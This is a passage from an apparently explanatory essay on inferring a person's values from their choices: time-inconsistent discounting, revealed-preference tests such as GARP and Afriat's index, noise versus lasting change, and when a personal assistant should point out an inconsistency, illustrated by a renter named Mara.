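Evans and colleagues model two kinds of people who discount in this way. Naive people don't foresee that they will change their minds, while sophisticated people foresee it and plan around it. In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

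The inference is Bayesian, like the updating of Mara's commute weight, but each hypothesis describes a whole decision-maker. It specifies how much the person values each restaurant, what they believe about which are open, whether they discount delayed rewards, whether they foresee that discounting, how impatient they are, and how random their choices are.

In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. Evans and colleagues' program estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. The detour is strong evidence of a preference for the café because it makes little sense unless the person was avoiding temptation.

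Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw similar conclusions. After seeing evidence that the walker preferred the café, 120 participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both routes. Another 71, who had not seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. In the test with three meals, 54% of 50 participants thought the person preferred the café, close to the program's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

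These experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble an onlooker's. They can't show that either set of inferences is correct, because the walkers were fictional. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, we would expect this agreement when programmers and participants share normative assumptions. The program also considers only the biases on its list, so it would attribute any other bias to the person's values, their beliefs or noise.

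Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that even knowing the right bias may not be enough to separate values from mistakes. In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the later benefits are worth 30. A hyperbolic discounter with k equal to 1 weights these steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

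A second person might gain 1 point from owning a membership, lose 1 by exercising and get no later benefit. This person also buys the membership and goes home, and prefers each of those actions by the same margin as the first person. Without discounting, the first person would gain 13 points by buying the membership and exercising, so encouragement to exercise would help them. The second would still do better to go home, and the encouragement would only annoy them.

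Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting their model covers, even with unlimited data on what a person does there. Choices in a different setting can help resolve it. If someone offered both people the benefits of exercise without the effort, only the first would care. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an adviser could usefully correct time inconsistencies, but the gym example shows how an adviser could try to correct someone who had made no mistake.

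Economists face a similar problem when they study sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choice probabilities determine only the differences between the long-run values of actions. To recover the rewards, researchers need further restrictions, such as fixing the reward of one action in every situation.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh their own and others' interests in economic games, concludes more optimistically that the values behind a choice can be recovered in fine detail from the choice itself. To do this, it assumes a model of utility, and it leaves richer models of reasoning for later work.

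*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the approach of Evans and colleagues. It estimates a language model's preferences together with the behavioural parameters that affect its choices, such as how much it discounts the future. The preference estimates then reflect uncertainty about what caused a choice, which is better than ignoring that uncertainty, but they account only for the explanations the researchers included.

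### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the problem to social media. It describes a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each post or video has probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q.

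While the reflective self is interested, an item is worth v on average. The time it takes could have been spent elsewhere at a value of W. The expected benefit of a visit is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p),

and the expected number of items is

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

The benefit is reduced by the loss from continuing to scroll after the reflective self has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected benefit is negative.

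Suppose v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.5 and nothing hooks the impulsive self. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | Items per visit | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0, q = 0.5) | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to stop (p = 0.75, q = 0.5) | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 10 |
| Harder still to stop (p = 0.8, q = 0.5) | 6 | 0 |

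The platform can measure the number of items in a visit but not the benefit to the user. Two of the changes raise the average visit from 2 items to 5, but one takes away most of the benefit and the other more than doubles it. If the platform keeps making the original content harder to stop, visits get longer until p reaches 0.8, after which the user stops visiting. The platform in this model is meant to make users happy, but it fails because it treats the time they spend as a measure of how much they benefit.

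A personal assistant could make the same mistake if it inferred Mara's preferences from the evenings she spends looking at penthouses she doesn't intend to rent. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when there are many of them. A signed lease is much better evidence than a click, though people also sign leases in a hurry.

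Kleinberg and colleagues get a definite answer about benefit because they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption, and they state it openly. It also lets them suggest extra evidence for platforms:

- Surveys can show whether longer visits go with greater satisfaction, if people's answers express the reflective self's view.
- The number of people who open the app is informative if the reflective self makes that decision.
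- A suggested break can reveal whether people were stuck, if it returns control to the reflective self. Many users leaving at the break would be a bad sign.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a similar division, in which the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. It examines how far ahead users must look to steer the algorithm towards their own interests. An assistant that learns only from behaviour leaves some of this steering to the user.

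### What else can break the tie

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns which ones work. An observer sees the choices but not how they turn out. Suppose the person is choosing between bus routes and remembers a quarter of late journeys as punctual. A route that is punctual 60% of the time then seems punctual 70% of the time. Someone with a perfect memory would behave in exactly the same way if every route really were as punctual as it seems to the first person. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two it is watching. An assistant with the real arrival times would have a better chance, and an observer can sometimes reveal a bias by changing what happens to the person.

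Confirmation bias is easier to detect in their model because people with it dismiss bad results more readily when they are already confident. To test for it, the observer makes the person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually abandons the option, but a biased person who is confident enough sticks with it. The observer must know what the person believed at the start, and the test can miss biases that don't depend on confidence. It would also be strange for an assistant to help a user by making their choices fail on purpose, and asking questions is a gentler way to start.

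Comparing users' choices can show how their biases differ but not the average bias they share. This limit applies to *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for training language models on people's judgements, which estimates how strongly each person's bias affects their choices between two answers. Suppose attractive photographs sway all renters. An assistant could learn from renters' choices that the photographs sway Mara more than most, but not whether renters overrate the flats in them or simply like living in attractive places.

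Mara could say what 20 minutes are worth to her. If she said €110, the first explanation in the table of her choices would look more likely. This assumes that her answer is closer to her values than her choices are, or at least wrong in different ways. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats choices and stated valuations as two noisy measures of the same preference. They can disagree even when the preference is stable, because one may be noisier than the other. If preferences are stable, the study's data imply that choices are the noisier measure. A gap between what Mara says and what she does may therefore come from noise rather than from a change of mind or a failure to live by her values.

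The assistant could also give more weight to decisions she made after careful thought. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to help people reach a reflective equilibrium, which similarly assumes that reflection removes more mistakes than it introduces. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

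Finally, a designer can state which conditions produce mistakes, for example by giving less weight to decisions people make when tired or rushed. This assumes that the condition affects a person's judgement without changing what is good for them. But an evening at home may be worth more to someone who is tired, just as €60 may matter more to Mara when her account is empty.

Chen's predicted self for judges relies on such an assumption when it leaves out legally irrelevant features, but the law helps determine which features those are. No law determines what should count when Mara chooses a flat, so she could set some of the rules herself, perhaps by telling the assistant to ignore anything she decides after 11 p.m. She might be wrong about when she makes her worst decisions, but the assumption would be hers and she could change it.

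## How inconsistencies are detected

Every test for inconsistency assumes something about how people choose. The mildest common assumption is that people can rank their options. Stronger assumptions put a fixed price on a person's time or predict their next decision. A test with stronger assumptions needs fewer choices to find a conflict, but more of the conflicts it finds come from a wrong assumption rather than from inconsistent decisions.

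An assistant with a record of a person's choices can look for four kinds of inconsistency: cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A), purchases that no ranking of the options can explain, choices that differ from what the assistant predicted, and choices that conflict with the person's stated values.

### Cycles

Suppose Mara chooses flat A over flat B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the flats fits all three choices. The assistant can find such cycles by drawing an arrow from each chosen option to the rejected one and looking for a path that returns to its start.

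A cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, is weak evidence of inconsistent preferences if the person made each choice only once. Someone who has a clear ranking of three flats but picks the wrong one of a pair one time in ten will produce a cycle 9% of the time, and someone who chooses at random will produce one 25% of the time.

Counting cycles is not a very good way to measure how inconsistent a person's choices are. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a person who chooses between options numbered from 0 to 101 and prefers the larger number in every pair but one. If the exception is the pair 0 and 2, there is one cycle of three options, but if it is 0 and 101, there are 100. Reversing that single choice removes all the cycles in both cases, so an assistant should count the choices it would have to reverse.

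Regenwetter and colleagues also show how a sensible person can appear to have cyclical preferences. In their example, a student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two of three meeting places. Over 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle. But she always picks the place closer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her ranking changes from day to day but is consistent within each day.

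A mixture of orderly rankings can't produce just any pattern of choices. Write P(A,B) for the share of occasions on which someone picks A over B. For any three options, the shares must satisfy

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. This adviser looks more consistent than Jim's because the majorities put A, B and C in order. But the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can explain the choices. If each choice followed a ranking, the adviser would rank A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, and so would pick A over C at least that often.

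The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people made cyclical choices between gambles, and many later studies reported similar results. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found violations of the inequality no more often than chance would produce. Their conclusion is disputed. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people whose majority choices were predictably cyclical. Jim's adviser would also fail a test based on majorities, so that finding alone doesn't refute the mixture explanation. However, a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time fitted most individuals' choices very well, and that model can produce real cycles.

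An assistant can avoid Jim's mistake only if it records the circumstances of a choice as well as the options. If Mara looks at flats near her office on weekdays and near her friends at weekends, what looks like a cycle in her preferences may be a difference between weekdays and weekends.

### Purchases that no ranking can explain

An assistant can detect that someone prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A only if the same flats appear in several of their choices. Purchases from a budget reveal more, because someone who buys one bundle of goods passes over every other bundle they could have afforded.

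Suppose a shopper buys two goods. When the first costs €1 and the second €2, they buy 2 units of the first and 5 of the second, written (2,5). When the prices are swapped, they buy (6,2).

| Prices | Cost of (2,5) | Cost of (6,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | €12 (bought) | €10 |
| (2,1) | €9 | €14 (bought) |

On the first trip, the shopper could have bought (6,2) and kept €2, but bought (2,5). On the second, they could have bought (2,5) and kept €5, but bought (6,2). These purchases conflict if the shopper always prefers more to less and their preferences stayed the same.

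The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose someone chose bundle x when they could afford bundle y, or a chain of such choices leads from x to y. They violate GARP if they also choose y when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases obeys GARP exactly when it could have come from someone maximising a fixed score that rises with the amount of each good. The theorem allows for almost any tastes, so an assistant can use it without knowing how much Mara should care about anything.

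GARP gives only a pass or a fail, while Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad a failure is. To calculate it, every budget is reduced to the same fraction e of what the person spent, and a purchase counts as evidence of a preference only over bundles that fit within the smaller budget. The index is the value of e at which the conflict disappears as e falls from 1. In the example, the first budget shrinks from €12 to €10 when e is 10/12. Below that value, (6,2) no longer fits, so the first purchase stops being evidence of a preference over it. Removing the conflict through the second purchase would require shrinking that budget from €14 to €9, a much larger cut, so the index is 10/12, or about 0.83.

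The shopper may therefore have wasted up to 17% of the first budget, because they spent €12 when €10 would have bought a bundle that their other purchase suggests they liked better. An index of 1 normally means that the choices don't conflict. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the test to the choices of AI models, points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if one bundle costs exactly as much as another.

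*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) calls Afriat's index arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality. Other measures give quite different impressions of the same two purchases:

| Measure | What it captures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | Fraction to which budgets must shrink to remove all conflicts | 0.83 |
| Houtman-Maks index | Largest share of choices that fit together | 0.50 |
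| Money pump index | Share of spending that a trader could extract | 0.27 |
| Minimum cost index | Cheapest way to discard the conflicting preferences, as a share of spending | 0.08 |

The trader in the third row buys (2,5) for €9 at the second set of prices and sells it to the shopper for €12 at the first. The trader also buys (6,2) for €10 and sells it for €14. The total profit is €7 on sales of €26.

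### Whether consistency is a trait

Evidence is mixed on whether consistency is a general ability. If it is, an assistant could learn from Mara's shopping how much to trust her decisions about flats.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that people whose decisions were one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19% more household wealth. According to the 2013 working paper, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions about how to split points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange. The computer then picked one decision and paid out one of its two accounts with equal probability. Consistency, measured by Afriat's index, averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's conflicts.

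The link with wealth applied to the person who managed the household's finances, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other differences. They interpret it as evidence of a decision-making ability that matters well beyond the experiment, but it is a correlation from a main sample of 517 households.

A high score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who always put every point into the same account would score a perfect 1, even when the other account offered more money with the same chance of paying out. When Choi and colleagues changed the test to penalise such choices, the average score fell to 0.733.

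Choi and colleagues list several reasons why people violate GARP, only some of which are mistakes. Some people miscalculate or click in the wrong place. Others use a rule of thumb because the problem is hard. A person's preferences may also depend on something the researchers didn't record, such as a point of comparison that changes between decisions.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Mingshi Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people's choices in an experiment and in a supermarket. (This is not the Daniel Chen who proposed the choice monitor.) The researchers gave 1,055 frequent customers of a chain in southern China 22 decisions much like the Dutch ones, and tested the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. Afriat's index averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated.

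Scores were more strongly correlated between similar tasks. Another 302 customers made three sets of decisions: about risk, sharing money with a stranger, and food. Correlations between their scores on the three sets ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different years were at best weakly related.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also reshuffled each person's pattern of spending across their budgets and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the reshuffled ones. Despite the similar averages, 77% of people passed this test in the experiment and only 23% did in the supermarket. Some of the apparent randomness arose because customers' preferences between meat and vegetables were different in spring than in autumn and winter, and also changed at mealtimes and for discounted goods. The researchers also had to reconstruct monthly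 budgets from receipts, which introduced errors.

One way to reconcile the two studies is that experiments partly measure how well people handle unfamiliar problems with numbers, a skill that might help more with choosing a mortgage than with buying vegetables. In any case, an assistant shouldn't assume Mara is careless about renting because her grocery purchases look erratic. It should also compare choices within one kind of setting before comparing them across settings, or it will count a change of season as a contradiction.

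### Mara's refusal in June

If Mara always places the same value on her time, her March decision implies that a minute is worth at least €5 a month to her, while her June refusal implies that it is worth at most €3, so the two decisions contradict each other.

Choices can sometimes contradict each other even without a fixed price. Suppose both offers started from the same flat, with the same rent and commute. In March she chose to pay €100 extra for the faster flat rather than stay with the basic one. In June she chose the basic flat over paying €60 extra for the faster one. Since anyone would rather pay €60 than €100 for the same thing, these preferences form a cycle, and no ranking explains them. But if the March offer cut a 50-minute commute to 30 and the June offer cut a 30-minute commute to 10, there is no cycle. She may care more about shortening a long commute than a short one.

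The logit model gives a less definite answer because it allows some variation in every choice. With weights of −1 for every €100 and −0.8 for every 10 minutes, the faster flat in June loses 0.6 points for rent and gains 1.6 for time, which puts it 1 point ahead. The predicted self takes it with a probability of 0.73, so Mara's refusal had a probability of 0.27, about the same as getting two heads from two coin tosses. An assistant using this model has little reason to call the refusal an inconsistency.

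The refusal is also evidence about the weights. After March, the assistant gave a probability of 0.59 to the commute weight of 0.8 and 0.41 to the smaller weight of 0.4. With the smaller weight, the faster flat leads by only 0.2 points in June and the chance of a refusal is 0.45. The probability of the larger weight becomes

(0.59 × 0.27) / (0.59 × 0.27 + 0.41 × 0.45) ≈ 0.46.

The assistant now rates it slightly more likely that saving 20 minutes is worth €80 to Mara than €160. Her refusal cost her a net €100 a month if the saving is worth €160, but only €20 if it is worth €80, in which case the decision was close.

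The assistant then has to decide whether to ask Mara about her decision or revise its model of her preferences. With only two choices on record, the model is more likely to be wrong. If a long history had already raised the probability of the larger weight to 0.99, the June refusal would lower it only to 0.98, and it would make more sense to ask about the decision. Revising the model after every unexpected decision can make later inconsistencies harder to detect. If Mara refused the flat because she was exhausted, the assistant would learn to predict the decisions she makes when exhausted and would be less likely to notice the next one.

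### False alarms over 100 choices

Mara could easily make 100 small choices between time and money in a few months, such as whether to take a taxi or a bus. Suppose the assistant's weights are exactly right and, as in June, she has a 0.73 probability of choosing the predicted option each time. She will still choose the other option about 27 times. If the assistant comments every time she does, she will get about 27 alerts even though her values haven't changed.

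Comparing choices in pairs makes this worse. Suppose that 50 of the choices offer to save 20 minutes for €100 and the other 50 offer the same saving for €60. Under the original weights, Mara should accept about 32 of the first group and refuse about 13 of the second. If we assume a fixed price per minute, each of those acceptances contradicts each of those refusals, which makes more than 400 contradictions like the one between March and June. All of them come from variation that the model predicts.

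A stricter standard reduces the number of false alarms. The table treats the choices as independent.

| Chance of an alert on a sound choice | Expected false alarms in 100 sound choices | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27 | Almost certain |
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 5% |

A strict standard also misses many inconsistencies. Under the original weights, the probability that Mara refuses a flat falls below 5% only if that flat scores at least about 3 points higher than the alternative. A flat that saved her 20 minutes would also have to cost at least €134 less. With such a noisy model, an assistant can safely comment only on choices that Mara would probably recognise as odd herself.

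When mistakes are rare, most of the alerts from even a good detector can be false. Suppose 5 of 100 choices are mistakes, and the assistant catches 4 of them but also flags 5% of the 95 sound choices. It then raises about 9 alerts, and fewer than half of them are correct. If it flags 27% of the sound choices, only 4 of about 30 alerts are correct.

The total number of departures is more informative than any one of them. If Mara's commute weight is 0.8, she would be expected to refuse about 27 of 100 offers like the one in June, and a count between 18 and 36 would be normal. If the weight is 0.4, the expected number is about 45. If she refuses 45, the assistant has good evidence against a weight of 0.8, but it still can't tell which refusals, if any, were mistakes.

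### Why a model of a judge can outperform the judge

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg's 1970 paper on "man versus model of man" provides a good argument for taking decisions seriously when they differ from what a model of the person predicts. Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. The formulas were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

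Suppose a judge uses a rule of thumb that gives the right answer in 80% of cases, but departs from it at random in one case in ten. The judge will be right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of cases. A model that learns the rule without the random departures will be right in 80%. The model is more accurate only because it applies the judge's rule in every case.

The result reverses if the judge's departures from the model are well informed. The judge and the model agree in nine cases out of ten, so their accuracy can differ only in the remaining tenth. If the judge is right in more than half of those cases, the judge is more accurate overall. This could happen if, for example, a witness was obviously lying and the model had no record of it.

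In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants New York City judges would release before trial. This "predicted judge" did better than the real ones, which suggests that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, whether a mood or a defendant's appearance, added more noise than useful information.

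Both comparisons had an outcome to check against, a diagnosis in one and defendants' behaviour after release in the other. Mara's choice of flat has no such outcome, so nobody can show that her predicted self chooses better than she does. Averaging also removes only random errors, so if Mara always underestimates how much a long commute will bother her, her predicted self will too.

In his work on courts, Chen distinguishes two ways judges can differ, and the distinction applies to any choice monitor. A model may predict harsher decisions for one judge than for another, or it may predict one judge's decisions less accurately because that judge is more erratic. He calls the second "difference in indifference". In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen suggests that low accuracy may identify cases in which the facts don't sway a judge strongly either way, so irrelevant influences have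 more effect. One such influence is the previous decision, as US asylum judges are 2 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they granted the one before.

A monitor for judges should check close cases carefully for irrelevant influences, because even a close case decides whether someone can stay in the country. When Mara's options are nearly tied, she loses little by taking either, so her assistant could usually leave those decisions alone.

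### Slips and lasting changes

Repeating a choice can help distinguish a slip from a change in values, because only the change should persist. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to the same question. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The main results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

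On average, people changed their answers to identical cases 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when the facts supported different answers and when they considered more of the facts. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well these models agreed. This separates instability in a person's answers from instability in the model fitted to them, which an assistant could easily confuse. For 55 people, answers to the repeated cases were unstable but the fitted models stayed much the same, which looks like noise around steady values. For another 49, the answers were stable but the models shifted. Most people were either stable in both ways (147) or unstable in both (153). The researchers set the cutoffs between stable and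 unstable at the median, so the group sizes partly reflect that choice.

Models each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training. An assistant would therefore probably send the most alerts to the people whose answers it predicted least accurately, unless it allowed for how much each person's answers varied.

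Mara's assistant can use the same Bayesian arithmetic as before to estimate whether a refusal is a slip or reflects a lasting change in her preferences. Suppose a long history has established that her commute weight was 0.8 until June, and the assistant assigns a 5% probability to a lasting drop to 0.4 starting then. A refusal like the one in June has a probability of 0.45 after such a drop and 0.27 without one, so each refusal multiplies the odds of a change by 1.67. The probability of a change is only 8% after one refusal and passes 50% after six in a row.

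Bigger changes are easier to detect. If Mara starts working from home and the weight she gives to her commute falls to zero, four refusals are enough to detect the change. But she could take ten years to make even four decisions about flats. For rare decisions, the assistant would need to ask her, or look at smaller choices that involve the same trade-off.

Even a lasting change may not reflect her values. In the kidney study, many people relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues say an AI system should follow the change in the second case but arguably not in the first. Because choices alone don't reveal why people changed, they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

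### Choices that clash with stated values

To compare a choice with something Mara has said, the assistant must first work out what her statement predicts. This is easy for a rule such as "I won't pay more than €1,200 a month", because a lease for €1,250 breaks it whatever weights the model has.

A statement such as "my commute matters more to me than the rent" is harder to test because its truth depends on which flats are available. Suppose one list of flats has rents that differ by up to €300 and commutes that differ by up to 20 minutes. Under Mara's original weights, rent can change a flat's score by 3 points and commuting by 1.6, so rent matters more. On a second list, rents differ by up to €100 and commutes by up to 40 minutes. With the same weights, rent can now change the score by 1 point and commuting by 3.2, so commuting matters more. An assistant that checked her statement against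 the first list would report a contradiction that it would not find using the second.

A precise figure is easier to test. If Mara says she would pay up to €110 a month to save 20 minutes, refusing to pay €60 conflicts with her statement. Even so, if that figure is right and her rent weight is still −1, the logit model gives the refusal a probability of 0.38. Her statement may also be incomplete, like some of the email rules in Li and colleagues' study, so the assistant should consider correcting it before concluding that Mara failed to follow it.

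### When two choices are really the same

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other by themselves. Whether two choices conflict depends on what the person was trying to do.

In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing if only one is left in the bowl. If there are two, the guest takes one. The guest is following a rule against taking the last apple, but the choices look irrational if the options are described only as "an apple" and "nothing", because adding a second apple reverses the guest's preference between them. The conflict disappears if the descriptions distinguish "the last apple" from "an apple that leaves one for somebody else".

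This objection applies to all the tests in this section, including GARP. The assistant's record may describe Mara's two offers as "20 minutes for €100" and "20 minutes for €60", while she may think of them as a way out of a crowded bus and a move away from her sister.

Taken to the extreme, the objection would make inconsistency impossible. Any two options differ in some way, if only in their date, so any apparent inconsistency could be explained by some difference between them. Somebody has to decide which differences count, and that decision rests on another normative assumption that can't be inferred from a person's choices.

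An assistant can still check whether a new description is useful. If Mara says that she refused the June flat because the street was noisy, the assistant can add street noise to its model of her preferences and see whether she also pays to avoid it in other choices. If she does, adding it will improve the model's predictions, and the June refusal may no longer look unusual. If her explanation applies to only one decision, it may still be true, but the assistant has no other choices to test it on.

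## When and how to show a user an inconsistency

An assistant that finds a conflict has to decide whether to mention it. A message takes some of the user's attention, and many of the conflicts will be false alarms. If the assistant does mention a conflict, it has to choose when to do so, what evidence to show and how to word it, and give the user an easy way to reply that it has misunderstood them.

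### Deciding whether to interrupt

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for such decisions. He built it into LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

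Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, because the program may act or hold back and the user may or may not want its help. The program should act when acting has the higher expected value. A version for Mara's assistant needs only three quantities. Let p be the chance that she would revise her decision after seeing a message, g what she would gain by revising it, and c the cost of interrupting her. Silence is worth 0. A message is worth g − c if she revises and −c if she doesn't, so the assistant should speak up when

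p × g > c.

In other words, p has to exceed c/g. If saving 20 minutes is worth €80 a month to Mara, refusing the June flat costs her €240 over a year's lease. That €80 is the lower of the assistant's two estimates. If reading the message and thinking again costs her the equivalent of €5, the message is worthwhile when the chance that she changes her mind is above about 2%.

The quality of the detector matters much more for smaller decisions. Suppose a wrong choice between a taxi and a bus costs Mara €3 and an interruption costs her 50 cents. An interruption is then worthwhile only if the chance of a useful revision exceeds 17%. The table uses the earlier example of 100 small choices, in which the assistant caught 4 of 5 mistakes, and is based on the assumption that she corrects every mistake it points out.

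| | Detector flags 5% of sound choices | Detector flags 27% of sound choices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | About 9 | About 30 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 46% | 13% |
| Gain from corrected mistakes | €12.00 | €12.00 |
| Cost of interruptions | €4.40 | €14.80 |
| Net result | +€7.60 | −€2.80 |
| Net result if she also reverses one in ten of the sound choices it flags | +€6.20 | −€10.50 |

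Both detectors catch the same mistakes, but Mara would be better off with no alerts than with alerts from the less accurate detector. The last row shows a weakness of the simple rule, which counts every revision as an improvement even though an alert can also lead someone to reverse a good decision. An assistant that ignores this possibility will interrupt too often.

Alerts are more worthwhile when they disrupt the user less. If each alert cost Mara 10 cents instead of 50, she would gain about €9 from the less accurate detector, provided that she reversed only real mistakes. Horvitz recommends making a system's wrong guesses easy to dismiss. LookOut's users could decline its help by closing the email or telling its animated character to go away, and if they didn't respond, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. But alerts that are easy to ignore are also easy to miss, so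 making them less disruptive may also make them less likely to help.

How much an interruption disrupts the user also depends on timing. Horvitz suggests that a program consider waiting until the user is less busy. If Mara turns down a flat during a meeting and the landlord will hold it until tomorrow, her assistant can wait until the evening to point out an inconsistency. If it waits until someone else has rented the flat, she can no longer change her decision, but she can still explain it and improve the preference model.

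If the assistant speaks up too early, reminding Mara of the March flat before she has thought about the June one, she may start from the old price instead of judging the new offer for herself. The best time is probably after she has reached a view and before she is committed to it.

### Three messages to Mara

If the assistant decides to speak up about the June flat, it could show her two choices side by side, tell her a rule it has inferred from them, or tell her that she is making a mistake.

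| Message | What it asserts | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| "In March you paid €100 more a month to save 20 minutes. Today you turned down 20 minutes for €60. Did anything change?" | She made these two choices | The flats differed in some other way that mattered to her |
| "A shorter commute seems to be worth at least €5 a month per minute to you. This flat would cost €3 per minute. Have we got that right?" | She puts a steady price on her time, and it is at least €5 per minute | She overpaid in March, or she cares more about shortening a long commute than a short one |
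| "Turning this flat down is probably a mistake. You paid more for the same saving in March." | Her March decision reflects what she values and today's doesn't | March was the mistake, or neither was |

Mara can check the first message against her own memory. It requires the fewest assumptions, and the question gives her room to mention something the assistant doesn't know. It still isn't neutral, because somebody designed the assistant to pick out the March decision and to describe both flats by rent and commuting time alone. A fairer version would also list the other differences on record, such as a balcony. (Steering people through the choice of what to show them is part of the dispute about manipulation.)

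The message with an inferred rule is more useful when the assistant has a long record, because it spares Mara from looking through 100 taxi rides. It also lets her correct the rule once instead of explaining every exception. With only two choices on record, though, the rule goes well beyond the evidence.

The assistant has no basis for the third message, because it can't tell from the two choices which one was wrong. A firm claim would be more reasonable if the rent exceeded an explicit limit Mara had set.

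Horvitz advises that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a date. An assistant that can't tell which of Mara's two decisions was mistaken can similarly show her both.

The strength of the message can also vary. Forethought's guardian angel would choose among five responses according to how serious the problem is and the context:

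- doing nothing,
- showing a subtle visual cue that the user can expand,
- asking a gentle question,
- giving an explicit warning with a detailed analysis,
- alerting a trusted outsider, if the user has allowed it.

It would also offer one-click alternatives, such as postponing the decision or getting a second opinion. These suit Mara's situation, since waiting a night might help her more than an argument about the value of her time.

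The assistant's response should depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the decision. A year's lease is serious, but the evidence that Mara made a mistake in June is weak, so a question fits better than a warning. For a taxi ride, the stakes hardly justify more than a small mark beside the booking.

### An experiment with pairs of flats

The best evidence on how to present a conflict comes from *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which people in the United States estimated the sale prices of 30 flats on New York's Upper West Side. Participants saw details such as floor area, number of bedrooms, monthly maintenance fee and distance to the subway. They first practised on ten other flats and learned the real price of each. After making their 30 estimates, they could change them.

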